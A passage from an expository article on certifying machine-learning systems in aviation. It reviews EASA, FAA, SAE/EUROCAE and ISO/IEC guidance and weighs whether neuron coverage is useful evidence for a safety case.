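Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of model can fit whatever their labels. With n = 1,000,000, d = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the error rate on new inputs could be 55 percentage points higher than in training. EASA says such limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks. It suggests that developers could for now use a large separate test set to calculate a limit that doesn't depend on the model's size. For robustness, it calls formal methods promising but says current ones seem limited to local evaluations.

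This guidance is not yet a finished set of rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a proposal for formal specifications from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper from June 2026. The proposed third issue, which EASA opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

### The other standards

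SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with three supporting reports due in mid-2027. The standard is still a draft, so it can't yet settle the question of neuron coverage.

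Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA will also initially exclude machine learning from levels A and B. At C and D, DO-178C requires statement coverage at most, so regulators haven't yet had to find a counterpart to MC/DC for learned systems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes meets the regulations. The network performs a level D function, for which DO-178C would not require structural coverage, so we can learn little from this case about what could replace that coverage. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. The agency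 wants evidence about the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles*, which describes safety-related properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. According to its summary, the document doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The summary mentions no measure of neuron coverage.

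The clearest official recognition of neuron coverage is in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a technical report on testing AI systems. It introduces testing based on a neural network's internal structure, and its contents list has headings for neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. The report offers guidelines and doesn't require anyone to use these measures. It names the oracle problem as the main challenge, which no coverage measure solves.

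ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a newer specification numbered TS 42119-2, gives more cautious guidance on where to apply structural techniques. It says that unit testing can use them on code beneath the level of the model, and that they address this code "rather than the model as a whole". It has separate stages for testing the data and the model. Its contents list also includes specialist coverage measures but does not name them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) gives a method for using formal verification to prove robustness, as a complement to statistical testing.

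None of this requires neuron coverage. EASA's objectives for verifying a trained model don't mention it, although a developer could presumably submit it as additional evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, express the most direct doubt about it, but they speak for themselves, not for a regulator.

### Whether to keep neuron coverage as evidence

The best reason to keep neuron coverage is that ODD coverage depends on a list written by people, who can leave something out. Suppose nobody lists glare from wet runways. The tests can cover every pair of listed parameters without including any glare. If recordings from real flights then activate neurons that no test activated, developers have a reason to examine those recordings and may notice what was missing. Simple neuron coverage takes little compute to measure, and a safety case can combine it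 with other kinds of evidence.

This hint is weak, because any large batch of new recordings will probably activate some new neurons. Developers can instead measure the diversity of input images, which was a better guide to faults than neuron coverage in the experiments described earlier.

The case against using neuron coverage is that people can misread the figure. An engineer used to DO-178C would take 100% coverage to mean that someone has explained and resolved each gap, but a developer can reach 100% neuron coverage by lowering the activation threshold, without explaining anything. Generating images to activate the remaining neurons can also make the tests worse, as with the driving scenes that turned completely white. A reviewer who sees the high figure may ask for less of the testing that would have found a problem.

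This objection is strong against using the percentage as a target or a reason to stop testing. It is weaker against using a list of inactive neurons to look for missing tests, as long as developers record what they find and don't treat an empty list as evidence of safety. Even then, they may spend a lot of time on neurons that don't reveal any missing tests.
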